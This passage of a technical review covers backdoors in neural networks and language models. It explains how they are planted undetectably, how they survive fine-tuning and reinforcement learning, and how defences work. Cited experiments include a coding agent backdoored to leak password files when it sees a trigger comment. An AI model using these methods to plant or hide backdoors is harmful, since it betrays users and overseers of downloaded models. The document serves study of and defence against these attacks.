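If training gives the features output weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the total is 0.8 × 0.905 − 0.6 × 0.637 = 0.34. Adding the key changes the sign of every term, so the total becomes −0.34 and the answer flips. This would happen with any output weights, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the output layer will learn. If the initial weights had been drawn honestly, adding the key would move each cosine by a different fraction of a turn, and the features would change in unrelated ways.

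The products are only close to half-integers, so the new total is not exactly the negative of the old one. If each of the *m* features is within δ of a perfect flip and the squares of the output weights add up to one, the error in the total is at most √*m* × δ. The proof assumes that the total for every valid input is larger than this error, because inputs very close to the decision boundary may not flip.

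### Why a detector would solve a hard problem

The honest *g*'s form a round cloud with as many dimensions as the input. The tampered ones form a cloud with the same overall shape, but in the key's direction they lie in thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Somebody who knows the key can see the layers by computing *g*·key for each point. Without the key, one would have to find the right direction among an enormous number, and in nearly every other direction the values look like an ordinary bell curve.

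The proof that this search is hard goes through a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). Somebody receives many pairs (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a list of normal random numbers and *z* lies between 0 and 1. Either every *z* is simply random, or each *z* is the fractional part of

γ(*y*·*s*) + a small random error

for a secret direction *s* and a fixed number γ. The task is to tell which.

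Suppose an efficient test could detect the backdoor. One could then solve CLWE as follows:

1. Keep only the pairs whose *z* is close to 0.5. If every *z* was random, the remaining *y*'s are ordinary normal draws. If the *z*'s came from the formula, the remaining *y*'s lie in layers.
2. Add ordinary random numbers in the other positions, since the key affects only some entries of the input.
3. Use the results as the *g*'s of a cosine network and train the output layer honestly.
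4. Run the test on the finished network. If it reports a backdoor, the *z*'s came from the formula.

Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved in 2021 that solving CLWE would give a quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on finding such vectors being infeasible. The argument doesn't depend on the training data, so the bank gains no advantage even if it supplies the data and reads every weight.

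The result also limits what anyone can certify about a classifier. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and some training methods are designed to produce classifiers that have none. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their backdoor works even when the output layer comes from such a method. An efficient test therefore cannot tell a robust classifier from one in which every input has an adversarial example.

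### A working version, and how much the key is worth

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the cosine backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed ten of the inputs. The network reached 68.8% accuracy, compared with 68.4% for a clean network on the same data. Adding the key flipped 87% of the backdoored network's answers. In this version δ was about 0.1, so the error could be as large as √1200 × 0.1 ≈ 3.5. When they reduced δ to 0.001, the key flipped at least 99.8% of the answers.

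They also ran six statistical tests on the weights and outputs, and none found a significant difference from a clean network. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. The same tests found no difference between two clean networks, which shows that they don't raise false alarms but not that they would catch a badly hidden backdoor. None of them looks for layers along an unknown direction. Collins and colleagues say that they chose their sizes for convenience, and that the hardness of CLWE concerns what happens as the sizes grow. The experiment shows that the backdoor works and is fairly easy to build, but the evidence that nobody can find it is still the proof.

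A more basic criticism is that the key may give its holder little advantage. Collins and colleagues also tried a random fake key, which flipped 49% of the answers. Somebody without the real key could try random changes and watch the output. If the attempts are independent, at least one of five will flip a given answer about 97% of the time. The real key's advantage is that it works the first time, without any queries. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make the same criticism in general terms in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They write that Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed whether outsiders could do as well as the key holder, and that outsiders can do better for the cosine backdoor.

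### ReLU features and a frozen first layer

Goldwasser and colleagues give a parallel result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its first-layer weights are again random and fixed. The network gives a positive answer when the average of the units' outputs exceeds a threshold, and training sets only that threshold. The attacker draws the first-layer weights with slightly more variance in one secret direction, which involves only a few input coordinates. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input makes the weighted sums more variable. Because ReLU keeps only the positive sums, the average rises past the threshold. The backdoor can change a negative answer to a positive one, but not the reverse.

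Finding the secret direction is an instance of sparse principal component analysis. The assumed hardness of this problem follows from the planted clique conjecture, the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell whether someone has hidden a moderately large group of mutually connected points in a random network.

This construction is less fully worked out than the cosine one, and the key again adds little. Normal inputs have length 1 and give an average output of about 0.40. If the secret direction has twice the normal variance and the attacker adds a vector of length 3 along it, the average rises to about 1.74. Adding a vector of length 3 in almost any other direction raises it to about 1.26, so an attacker could exceed a threshold near 0.40 without knowing the secret direction.

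Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor gives the key holder an advantage that outsiders provably lack. It applies to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix with fewer outputs than inputs. The attacker picks a key of +1s and −1s and draws the matrix so that multiplying it by the key gives almost zero. Adding the key to an input then hardly changes the first layer's output, so the network's final output hardly changes either. The key holder can therefore make two very different inputs produce nearly the same output, for example to get a prohibited image past a filter. This is a different harm from flipping an answer with a small change to the input, but it is taught under the same name. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, defines an undetectable backdoor by distant inputs that receive the same output.

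An honest random matrix of the right shape very probably has such keys too, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The tampered matrix is statistically close to an honest one, so even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell them apart. With *n* inputs and *m* first-layer outputs, the gap between the two probabilities in the definition above is at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, that is roughly 0.1, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. The proof also requires whole-number inputs and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.

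### A user who trains on supplied features

In all of these constructions, the attacker does the whole training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that outsources training, not a user who downloads initial weights. But their attacker runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. This implies, although the paper does not say so, that someone else could do the training. If a supplier provided the cosine features and the user trained the output layer on its own data, the user would get the same backdoored classifier. The supplier would need no surrogate data, and the user could read every weight and watch every training step without finding the backdoor.

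The supplier would still have to choose δ without knowing how far the user's inputs will lie from the decision boundary, though it could make δ very small. Someone would then have to get the altered input to the classifier, and the input would have to consist of numbers that can be changed slightly. A loan application fits this description better than the billing firm's letters do.

A more serious limit is that the features must stay fixed. Most users start from random weights and train all of them, and the paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can survive that. Collins and colleagues did not test it either. A rough calculation for their network suggests that the backdoor would be fragile. The key has length 6.3, and a typical *g* has length 8. If training moves a *g* by 0.04 in the key's direction, which is 0.5% of the length of *g*, then *g*·key shifts by 0.25, a quarter-turn,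 and the feature no longer flips. A movement in a random direction would have to be about 4% of the length of *g* to have the same effect. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, ordinary training from a random start moved the weights by 95% of their final size. How far training moves the weights in the key's direction depends on the user's data, so this calculation doesn't prove that the backdoor would disappear. But the result provides little evidence about what happens when a user trains the whole network.

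### A signature check that training leaves alone

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that can survive gradient descent, but it doesn't involve random weights, and someone who reads the weights may find it. The backdoor uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key.

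The attacker takes any finished classifier and adds a second network beside it. This network treats one part of the input as a message and another as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the added network replaces the classifier's answer with the one the attacker wants; otherwise, the answer is unchanged. To use the backdoor, the attacker overwrites a small part of the input with a valid signature.

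The backdoor is black-box undetectable because finding an input that sets it off would require forging a signature. Even somebody who reads the weights, finds the signature check and has seen other people use the backdoor can't set it off. The cosine backdoor is much less secure in this respect, since anybody who has one input from before and after the change can subtract them to get the key.

None of the user's training examples contains a valid signature, so a signature check that ends in a ReLU or threshold unit outputs zero on all of them. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change the check's weights, as with any inactive unit.

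The paper extends this to a general theorem. Any network that outputs 0 or 1 can be replaced by three copies of itself side by side, with a final unit that outputs the majority answer. When all three copies output 1, the final unit receives a total of 3 and compares it with 1.5. Changing a single weight can alter at most one copy's answer, which leaves a total of at least 2 and the same majority. A small change in any one weight therefore doesn't affect the network's output, so every gradient is zero for any loss that depends only on the outputs, and gradient descent never changes the network. An L2 penalty depends on the weights themselves, so it would still change them.

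Persistence makes the network look much less natural. The protected network is about three times as large as the original and has an extra layer. It also relies on threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1 and have zero gradient almost everywhere, even without the copies. Developers avoid training networks made of such units for that reason.

If a supplier of initial weights makes the whole network persistent, the user's loss stays the same from the first step, and the user will notice at once. The supplier would have to protect only the signature check and leave the rest trainable. In the basic case, the supplier can't add a second network anyway, because it supplies only numbers for a published design. The billing firm would also discard the last layer, where the backdoor overrides the answer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that one kind of signature check fits into a four-layer network with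 threshold and sine units. They expect it to look more natural, but they can't prove that it is undetectable. In the master's thesis *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, van Harskamp (2025) implemented signature backdoors with two signature schemes, as well as two backdoors that manipulate random initial weights.

### Language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deeper networks and to language models. Its main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. This can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

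According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the method is far too inefficient for practical use, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. The proof therefore compares one obfuscated model with another. A user who expected an ordinary language model would have good reason to suspect both. The result doesn't show that a supplier could hide such a backdoor in the file that the billing firm downloads.

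Bogdanov and colleagues also mention work from 2026 that uses sparse principal component analysis to hide backdoors in pretrained image classifiers. Pretrained models are closer to what users download than random initial weights are. The next section covers practical attacks on pretrained models, which are supported by experiments rather than proofs.

### Randomness that the user can trust

If an attacker tampers only with the random numbers, using honestly generated ones prevents the attack. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to get such numbers when somebody else does the training.

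The user can defend against this backdoor by supplying the random numbers. A user who trains its own output layer can either draw the features with trusted software or shuffle the ones it received, as with reordered weights. The shuffle needs to put the entries of each *g* in their own random order, so that the products with the key are no longer close to half-integers.

The supplier can instead prove that it drew the numbers honestly. Some cryptographic proofs let a user check a long computation without repeating it, but producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the computation itself.

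Several parties can also generate a random number together. Suppose three companies each put a number from 0 to 99 in a sealed envelope, open the envelopes at the same time, add the numbers and keep the last two digits. The result is random if at least one company chose its number at random and kept it secret until then. In practice, cryptographic commitments replace the envelopes, and the training software uses the result as its random seed.

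None of these methods carries over directly to pretrained weights. The billing firm can't supply the random numbers for a model that already exists, and it can't afford a new pretraining run. A seed from a joint coin toss would also have to exist before pretraining began.

A proof that the starting weights were random would do little to protect the user of a pretrained model, because a malicious supplier can still plant a backdoor through the training data or by editing the weights after pretraining. A useful proof would have to cover all of pretraining, on data that the user has reason to trust. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified training protects only against a provider of computing power, and that a provider of expertise is considerably harder to guard against. The supplier of a pretrained model provides both, and usually chooses the data too.

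### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input many times and averaging the network's answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every entry and the network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the averaged outputs for two inputs differ by at most

3.84 × (distance between the inputs) / σ

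so enough noise makes a small change to the input ineffective. The guarantee holds for any network, however maliciously somebody built it.

Noise also hides the information the classifier needs. For Collins and colleagues' key, which has length 6.3, the formula requires a σ of about 97 to keep the difference below 0.25. If the inputs are mostly numbers around 1, that much noise would leave nothing useful. The formula describes the worst case, and the noise does less damage when the key is short compared with a typical input. But the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's change will be, and an attacker who knows σ can prepare a backdoor that uses a larger change.

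*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) takes a different approach, using a technique called random self-reducibility, which relies on structure in the correct answers. A linear function is the simplest example. Suppose the correct answer for an input (*u*, *v*) is 3*u* + 2*v*, and the user wants the answer for (5, 1). The user picks a random pair, say (2, 7), and runs the model on (2, 7) and on the sum of the two pairs, (7, 8), rather than on (5, 1) itself. An accurate model outputs 20 and 37, and the difference, 17, is the correct answer for (5, 1).

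The model never receives the original input, only questions that each look random on their own, so whatever an attacker hid in the input doesn't reach the model in a usable form. If the model is wrong on 1% of random questions, the difference between its two answers in a pair is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the user can repeat the procedure with new random pairs and take the most common result. The user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor or be able to read the weights. Lecture slides from MIT present this kind of defence as a way to overcome undetectable backdoors by efficiently cleaning up the trained model.

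*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* shows that the method works when the correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions dominated by a few strong periodic patterns. It calls the evidence preliminary and leaves open whether the method would also work for broader families of functions that are common in real data. The billing firm's task has no known structure of this kind. Nobody can add two letters together and work out the right queue for one from the queues of the other and the sum.

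## Pretrained weights whose backdoor survives fine-tuning

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted backdoors in a pretrained language model, and the backdoors kept working after a user had fine-tuned all of the model's weights. In their scenario, the supplier might publish the file as a copy of a well-known model or as a version specialised for some field.

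If the supplier simply trains the model to give a chosen answer to texts that contain the trigger, the user's later training on clean data may overwrite the backdoor. The two rounds of training may also interfere with each other and leave the user with a poor model.

### Planning for the user's training

Let *B*(*w*) be the backdoor loss, which is low when a model with weights *w* gives the supplier's chosen answer to inputs that contain the trigger. Let *L*(*w*) be the user's task loss, and FT(*w*) the weights that the user reaches by fine-tuning from *w*. A supplier who controlled the final weights would minimise *B*(*w*). A supplier of initial weights has to solve a two-level problem:

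choose *w* to minimise *B*(FT(*w*)), where FT(*w*) approximately minimises *L*, starting from *w*

The user's task loss after fine-tuning must also be about as low as it would have been from clean weights.

To judge a single candidate *w* exactly, the supplier would have to carry out a whole fine-tuning run, and it doesn't know the user's settings. Kurita and colleagues look only at the first step of that run. Write *b* for the gradient of the backdoor loss and *g* for the gradient of the task loss, both at *w*. If the weights change by a small amount *d*, the backdoor loss changes by about *b*·*d*, the sum over all weights of gradient times change. The user's first step is *d* = −η*g*, so

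*B*(*w* − η*g*) − *B*(*w*) ≈ −η(*b*·*g*)

with an error that shrinks as η².

Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.01, and *b* = (2, −1). If *g* = (−1, 1), the inner product *b*·*g* is −2 − 1 = −3, and the user's step raises the backdoor loss by 0.03. If *g* = (1, 1), the inner product is 1 and the step lowers the backdoor loss by 0.01, so the user strengthens the backdoor by training on clean data.

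The supplier therefore minimises

*B*(*w*) + λ max(0, −*b*·*g*)

The second term, scaled by λ, is a penalty that applies only when the inner product is negative. A supplier who can't see the user's data calculates *g* from surrogate data.

The derivation covers one step, but fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands, and the inner product can turn negative in later steps. Experiments are needed to show whether the penalty works over a full training run.

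### Words that the user's data hardly contain

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. These numbers are weights, but the task loss gives a word's embedding no gradient from a batch that doesn't contain the word. If a word never appears in the user's data, fine-tuning leaves its embedding almost exactly as the supplier set it, just as it does with the weights of an inactive unit.

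Kurita and colleagues used short, rare strings such as "cf" as triggers and set the triggers' embeddings with a method they call embedding surgery. The supplier finds ordinary words associated with the answer it wants, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive film review. It averages their embeddings, replaces each trigger's embedding with that average, and then trains the model on the backdoor loss with the penalty. The user's training probably helps the attack, since a model that sorts reviews must keep treating words like "great" as positive.

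In a test where the user trained with a high learning rate, the attack success rate was 63% when surgery came before penalised training and 35% when it came after. The second order did worse than either penalised training alone (51%) or surgery alone (39%).

### Results with and without the user's data

The main experiments used BERT, a language model from Google that was then a common starting point. The user trained all the weights for three passes over the data on one of three tasks, which were classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, detecting toxic posts, and filtering spam. The supplier wanted the model to classify texts with the trigger as positive, non-toxic or legitimate. The attack succeeds when the model misclassifies a negative, toxic or spam text with triggers added.

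Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the score on clean texts, both in per cent. The score is accuracy for sentiment and macro F1 for the other tasks. Macro F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms and gives the two classes equal weight.

| Task and supplier's data | Poisoned examples only | With penalty | With penalty and surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, user's dataset | 100 / 91.5 | 100 / 93.1 | 100 / 92.3 |
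| Sentiment, IMDb reviews | 14.5 / 83.1 | 99.8 / 92.7 | 100 / 92.2 |
| Sentiment, Yelp reviews | 100 / 90.8 | 100 / 92.4 | 100 / 92.3 |
| Sentiment, Amazon reviews | 100 / 91.4 | 100 / 92.2 | 100 / 92.4 |
| Toxicity, user's dataset | 99.2 / 78.3 | 100 / 79.3 | 100 / 79.3 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 74.2 / 81.2 | 80.4 / 79.4 | 96.7 / 80.7 |
| Toxicity, Twitter posts | 79.5 / 77.3 | 87.1 / 79.7 | 100 / 80.9 |
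| Spam, user's dataset | 97.1 / 41.0 | 0.4 / 98.8 | 57.8 / 98.8 |
| Spam, Lingspam emails | 97.3 / 41.0 | 24.5 / 68.1 | 60.5 / 68.8 |

Untampered models scored 92.9 on sentiment, 80.2 on toxicity and 99.0 on spam. They misclassified 4.2% of the texts with triggers on sentiment, 7.3% on toxicity and 0.4% on spam.

For sentiment and toxicity, a supplier with surrogate data did almost as well as one who had the user's dataset. The full method lowered clean performance by less than one point in every case. Backdoors trained in with poisoned examples alone often survived fine-tuning too. The penalty and the surgery mattered most when the surrogate data was a poor match for the task.

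The full method did worse on spam, succeeding on only 58% of emails even with the user's dataset. With surrogate data it reached 61%, but the clean score fell from 99 to 69, low enough that any user would reject the filter. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such obvious signals that a few odd words can't outweigh them.

The attacker also has to get enough triggers into the text. The experiments inserted one trigger into film-review sentences of about 11 words, three into posts of about 32 words and 30 into email chains of about 328 words. Thirty nonsense words in a letter to the billing firm would look strange to a reader, but less conspicuous triggers can also work. With knowledge of the user's dataset, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers, and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time, with 92% accuracy on clean text. A company could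 use such a backdoor to make a classifier read every review of its products as positive, since the reviewers would write the company's name themselves.

### A normal loss curve and a faster learning rate

As with other backdoors, the loss curve and clean accuracy look normal because the user's texts lack the trigger. A model backdoored with the full method had 92.3% accuracy on sentiment, against 92.9% for an untampered model, a difference that would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. The user could test every word in the vocabulary for its effect on the answers, which is a way of recovering triggers from weights.

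The user can unknowingly weaken the backdoor by training faster. When Kurita and colleagues multiplied the learning rate by 2.5, the attack's success rate on the sentiment task fell from 100% to 65%. With smaller batches as well, it was 63% when the supplier had the user's dataset and 50% to 56% when it had surrogate data. On the toxicity task, the success rate was still at least 82%. Preparing the attack with the faster settings didn't restore its success on sentiment. The faster settings also lowered the accuracy of an untampered sentiment model by two points, and a user who knows of no attack has no reason to accept that loss.

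### Which layers hold the backdoor

An earlier attack on image models avoided the problem of fine-tuning by relying on layers the user doesn't train. Users with little data often freeze most of a pretrained model and train only its last layers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li et al., 2019) planted a "latent backdoor" at the 14th of 16 layers. It survived only if the user left the layers up to that point frozen, and training any earlier layer reduced the attack success rate to 0%.

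The user doesn't know which layer holds the backdoor, so the safe choice is to train all of them. But Yao and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of data, accuracy fell as the user trained more layers. If full fine-tuning is practical, this attack is mainly of historical interest.

*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021) targets layers that hardly change even when the user trains the whole network. Fine-tuning a language model mostly alters the last layers, which are more specific to the task. The first layers hold more general knowledge and change little. Ordinary poisoning calculates the backdoor loss from the model's final output, so it also changes mainly the last layers, where the user's training will overwrite the backdoor. The layerwise attack calculates a backdoor loss from the output of every layer, which makes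 the early layers respond to the trigger as well.

The test used a learning rate five times Kurita and colleagues' standard one and twice the top of the usual range for BERT. When the attacker had the user's dataset, the success rate on film-review sentences was 12% for ordinary poisoning, 18% for penalised training and 57% for the layerwise attack. An untampered model made the same error on 9% of the texts. With surrogate data, the layerwise attack still reached 51%. The comparison somewhat favours the layerwise attack, because the penalised version did not use embedding surgery, which had helped most at high learning rates in the earlier experiments.

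The layerwise attack was much weaker on long texts. On IMDb reviews, which average about 230 words, a single trigger succeeded in 44% of cases when the supplier had the user's dataset and in 15% when it had only the short sentences. Using ten triggers per review raised the 15% to 56%. The attack also lowered accuracy on the film-review sentences by three points, more than Kurita and colleagues' method had. The layerwise paper also proposed a trigger made of two rare words that have no effect separately. It was slightly less successful on sentiment, but a user who tests one word at a time won't find it.

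### A supplier who doesn't know the task

Unlike the attacks on language models described so far, *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) does not assume that the supplier knows even roughly what the user will do. BERT is pretrained to guess hidden words in ordinary text. The supplier continues this pretraining on a mixture of normal text and text with triggers, and replaces the correct words with random ones wherever the text has a trigger. The model learns to produce a wrong internal representation of any text that contains a trigger, which worsens its performance on every task that uses the representation.

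Users then fine-tuned the model for ten tasks, including sentiment, question answering and finding names in text. On clean inputs, performance fell by about 1% or less on eight of the ten tasks, and by 8% on the worst. With a trigger in the text, accuracy on sentiment fell from 92% to 51%, about the same as guessing between two classes. The score for finding names fell from 88 to 41. Question answering lost less, about a fifth to a quarter of its score.

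In exchange for this generality, the supplier gives up control over which mistakes the backdoored BERT makes when the trigger appears. At the billing firm, a letter with the trigger might land in any of the four queues. That's enough to disrupt the firm's work, but it doesn't let the supplier send a particular letter to payments.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the correct words in pretraining with their opposites instead of random words, the backdoor disappeared in fine-tuning. They think this is because opposites occur in the same contexts ("the film was good", "the film was bad"), so the model's representation of the text hardly had to change.

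### Mixing in weights from a trusted original

*Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defence for users who have a clean earlier version of the suspect model. In the paper's scenario, the supplier takes the official BERT, fine-tunes it for a task while adding a backdoor, and publishes the result. The user wants this model because they have only 64 labelled examples, but they can download the official BERT from a source they trust.

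For each weight, the user randomly keeps either the suspect value or the original one, then fine-tunes the mixed model on the few clean examples available. Mixing damages both the backdoor and the model's skill at the task, and fine-tuning repairs only the skill. Because some attacks place the backdoor in the embeddings of rare words, the user also compares the suspect embeddings with the original ones and restores the original values for the 200 words whose embeddings changed most relative to how often the words occur.

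The table gives averages over seven attacks, including versions with embedding surgery. All of them had a success rate of 100% before any defence.

| Task | Success after plain fine-tuning | Success after Fine-mixing | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 100% | 16.6% | 91.7% | 89.5% |
| IMDb reviews | 100% | 17.9% | 93.3% | 91.6% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 12.0% | 95.5% | 93.6% |

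Plain fine-tuning on 64 examples had no effect on the backdoors, presumably because so little training barely changes the weights. Fine-mixing removed most of the backdoors and lowered accuracy by about two points, but one attack on the IMDb task still succeeded 66% of the time.

The need for a trusted original limits the defence more than these numbers do. The billing firm has 18,000 training letters, so if it had a clean version of its pretrained model, it could train that and ignore the suspect file. If the suspect file is the only version, the firm has nothing to mix it with. Another supplier's model won't work, because the weights of two separately trained networks don't correspond. Fine-mixing is useful when the supplier has added something valuable to a public model that the user can't easily reproduce.

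Merging can also help defend against backdoors in third-party LoRA matrices. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an experiment in which merging backdoored LoRA matrices with defensive ones reduced the backdoor's effect.

### Supervised fine-tuning of current models

The language models that users download today are far larger than BERT, which has about a hundred million weights and is mostly used to classify text. They also write text and increasingly operate tools. Recent evidence suggests that an ordinary backdoor in these models loses most of its effect if the user trains for long enough, but that a supplier who prepares for that training can preserve much more of the effect.

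In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors in models that users fine-tune several times, first on clean data for the task the backdoor targets and then on unrelated tasks. In models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, established attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds.

Cui and colleagues' attack uses the same inner product as Kurita and colleagues' penalty, but to choose the trigger rather than to adjust the weights for a fixed trigger. The supplier searches for a string of words for which the backdoor gradient and the task gradient point in similar directions. In one comparison on the film-review sentences, the gradients for an ordinary trigger had a similarity of 0.20 (where 1 means the same direction), and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 70% after fine-tuning. With the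 optimised trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%. Cui and colleagues report that the attack kept over 99% of its effect across all the experiments, and that training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting old skills also help to preserve the backdoor.

An attack's high success rate on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another. In their fine-tuning survey, Li and colleagues reran representative attacks under the same conditions. Attacks that edit a model's weights directly had worked on earlier models but lost their effect on modern open ones. Other researchers had reported that one backdoor spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but it failed entirely in models with one to four billion weights.

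### Reinforcement learning

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test to what companies like Cursor do with a downloaded model. They backdoored three Qwen coding models so that a certain comment in a program file made the model send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The supplier knew that the user would build a programming agent and which software the user would build it with, but had none of the user's data. The user trained each model with 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming sessions, then 150 steps of reinforcement learning with a reward for solving software problems.

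The experiments covered both an ordinary backdoor and a prepared one. To prepare a backdoor, the supplier trains the backdoored model further before release, to strengthen the backdoor and make its inner product with clean training positive. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model size | Backdoor | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
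| 3 billion weights | Prepared | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion weights | Prepared | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion weights | Prepared | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started with a 100% success rate, so supervised fine-tuning caused most of the drop. Reinforcement learning then barely changed the success rates that remained. This makes sense if the reward depends only on solving problems and the trigger never appears, because the training then doesn't act on the backdoor directly. When the trigger came at the first possible point in a session, success rose during reinforcement learning in two cases, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, and Zhan and colleagues say they don't know whether the increases are reproducible.

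A low attack success rate is less reassuring for an agent than for a classifier. The attacker needs a password file to leak only once and can put the comment in many places. If the attack has an independent 7% chance of working each time the agent encounters the comment, ten encounters give the attacker about an even chance of at least one success.

On the largest model, however, the attack was easy to detect. The original 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 standard software problems. After the supplier inserted the ordinary backdoor, it solved 20, and the user's training didn't repair the damage. A user who ran the standard test before training would see that something was wrong with the download. The smaller models had solved none of the problems even before the attack, so their scores could not fall. The 7-billion-parameter model, where the prepared backdoor worked best, solved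 only 9% of the problems even after the user's training. Nobody has yet shown in this setting that a supplier can put a persistent backdoor into a strong agent without weakening it.

### LoRA

Training with LoRA may leave a user more exposed to a backdoor than full fine-tuning would, because the supplied weights stay in the finished model unchanged. The embedding of a trigger word, for example, normally keeps the exact value the supplier gave it. The matrices that LoRA adds can still suppress the backdoor by changing how later layers process the trigger, but training on clean data does not particularly encourage this.

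Few experiments directly test whether a backdoor in pretrained weights survives LoRA fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues tried full fine-tuning, replaying old data and freezing part of the model, but not LoRA. In the experiments on merging LoRA matrices, the backdoor is in the matrices themselves. It's reasonable to expect an ordinary backdoor to survive LoRA at least as well as it survives full fine-tuning, but this is an inference from how LoRA works.

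### Removing an unknown backdoor by planting a known one

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence that requires neither the attacker's trigger nor a trusted original model. The user plants a harmless backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

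In 115 experiments on an agent with eight billion weights, planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the first backdoor survived at least partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. Training the second backdoor away then removed nearly all of what remained. The first backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with one form of this training and in 14 of 18 with another. The first form of training lowered ordinary task performance by about four percentage points.

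Backdoors were harder to remove when the supplier had planted several in the same model. With up to four planted together, the user's second backdoor erased only about 36% of them, although training that second backdoor away afterwards cleared 19 of 21. Traces of the old trigger remained in the activity of the model's middle layers after the behaviour had gone, and Huang and colleagues didn't test whether later training could bring the behaviour back. These experiments also used ordinary backdoors. A backdoor prepared to survive training, like the one Zhan and colleagues made, might leave the user with considerably more to remove.

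## Pretrained weights that turn harmful only when the user fine-tunes them

The backdoors that Kurita and colleagues planted already work when the user downloads the file, so anyone who knows the trigger could set them off before any fine-tuning. Other researchers have made pretrained weights that behave normally as supplied and misbehave only after the user fine-tunes them, even though the user's training data is clean.

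An early version of this attack targeted image classifiers. *Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) plants a backdoor that stays inactive until someone fine-tunes the model. The supplier maximises the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the gradients of ordinary and malicious examples.

The inner product *b*·*g* from the previous section helps explain why this could work. When it is positive, the user's steps on clean data build the backdoor. In the earlier example, where it was 1, one step lowered the backdoor loss by 0.01. If the gradients stayed aligned, 500 such steps would lower it by 5.

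To align the gradients, the supplier has to know roughly what the user's gradients will look like. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Dormant Backdoor* that the method requires the user's data or a close substitute, which a supplier rarely has. More recent attacks instead simulate the user's fine-tuning on surrogate data.

### Simulating the user's fine-tuning

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAB, short for "finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors", an attack on language models that doesn't require a trigger in the input. The supplier copies the current weights, briefly fine-tunes the copy on surrogate data and measures how strongly it misbehaves. The supplier then adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will misbehave more, and repeats this many times.

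*B*(*w*) is again low when the model shows the planted behaviour, and FT(*w*) now stands for the result of the simulated run. The simulation term in the supplier's loss is

*M*(*w*) = *B*(FT(*w*))

This is the same two-level problem that Kurita and colleagues faced, but they looked only one step ahead.

The simulation term alone would not keep the released model harmless, because a model that already misbehaves may well go on misbehaving after training. The supplier therefore adds a reference term

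*R*(*w*) = KL(*w*, *w*(ref))

where *w*(ref) is a clean model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the two models' next-word probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical. The texts for this comparison include some that concern the planted behaviour, such as harmful requests with refusals. In one test with a weak reference term, the model refused 96% of harmless questions before any fine-tuning, so the behaviour wasn't dormant at all.

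The last term stands in for training runs that the supplier has not simulated. It adds random noise ε to the weights and rewards the planted behaviour there:

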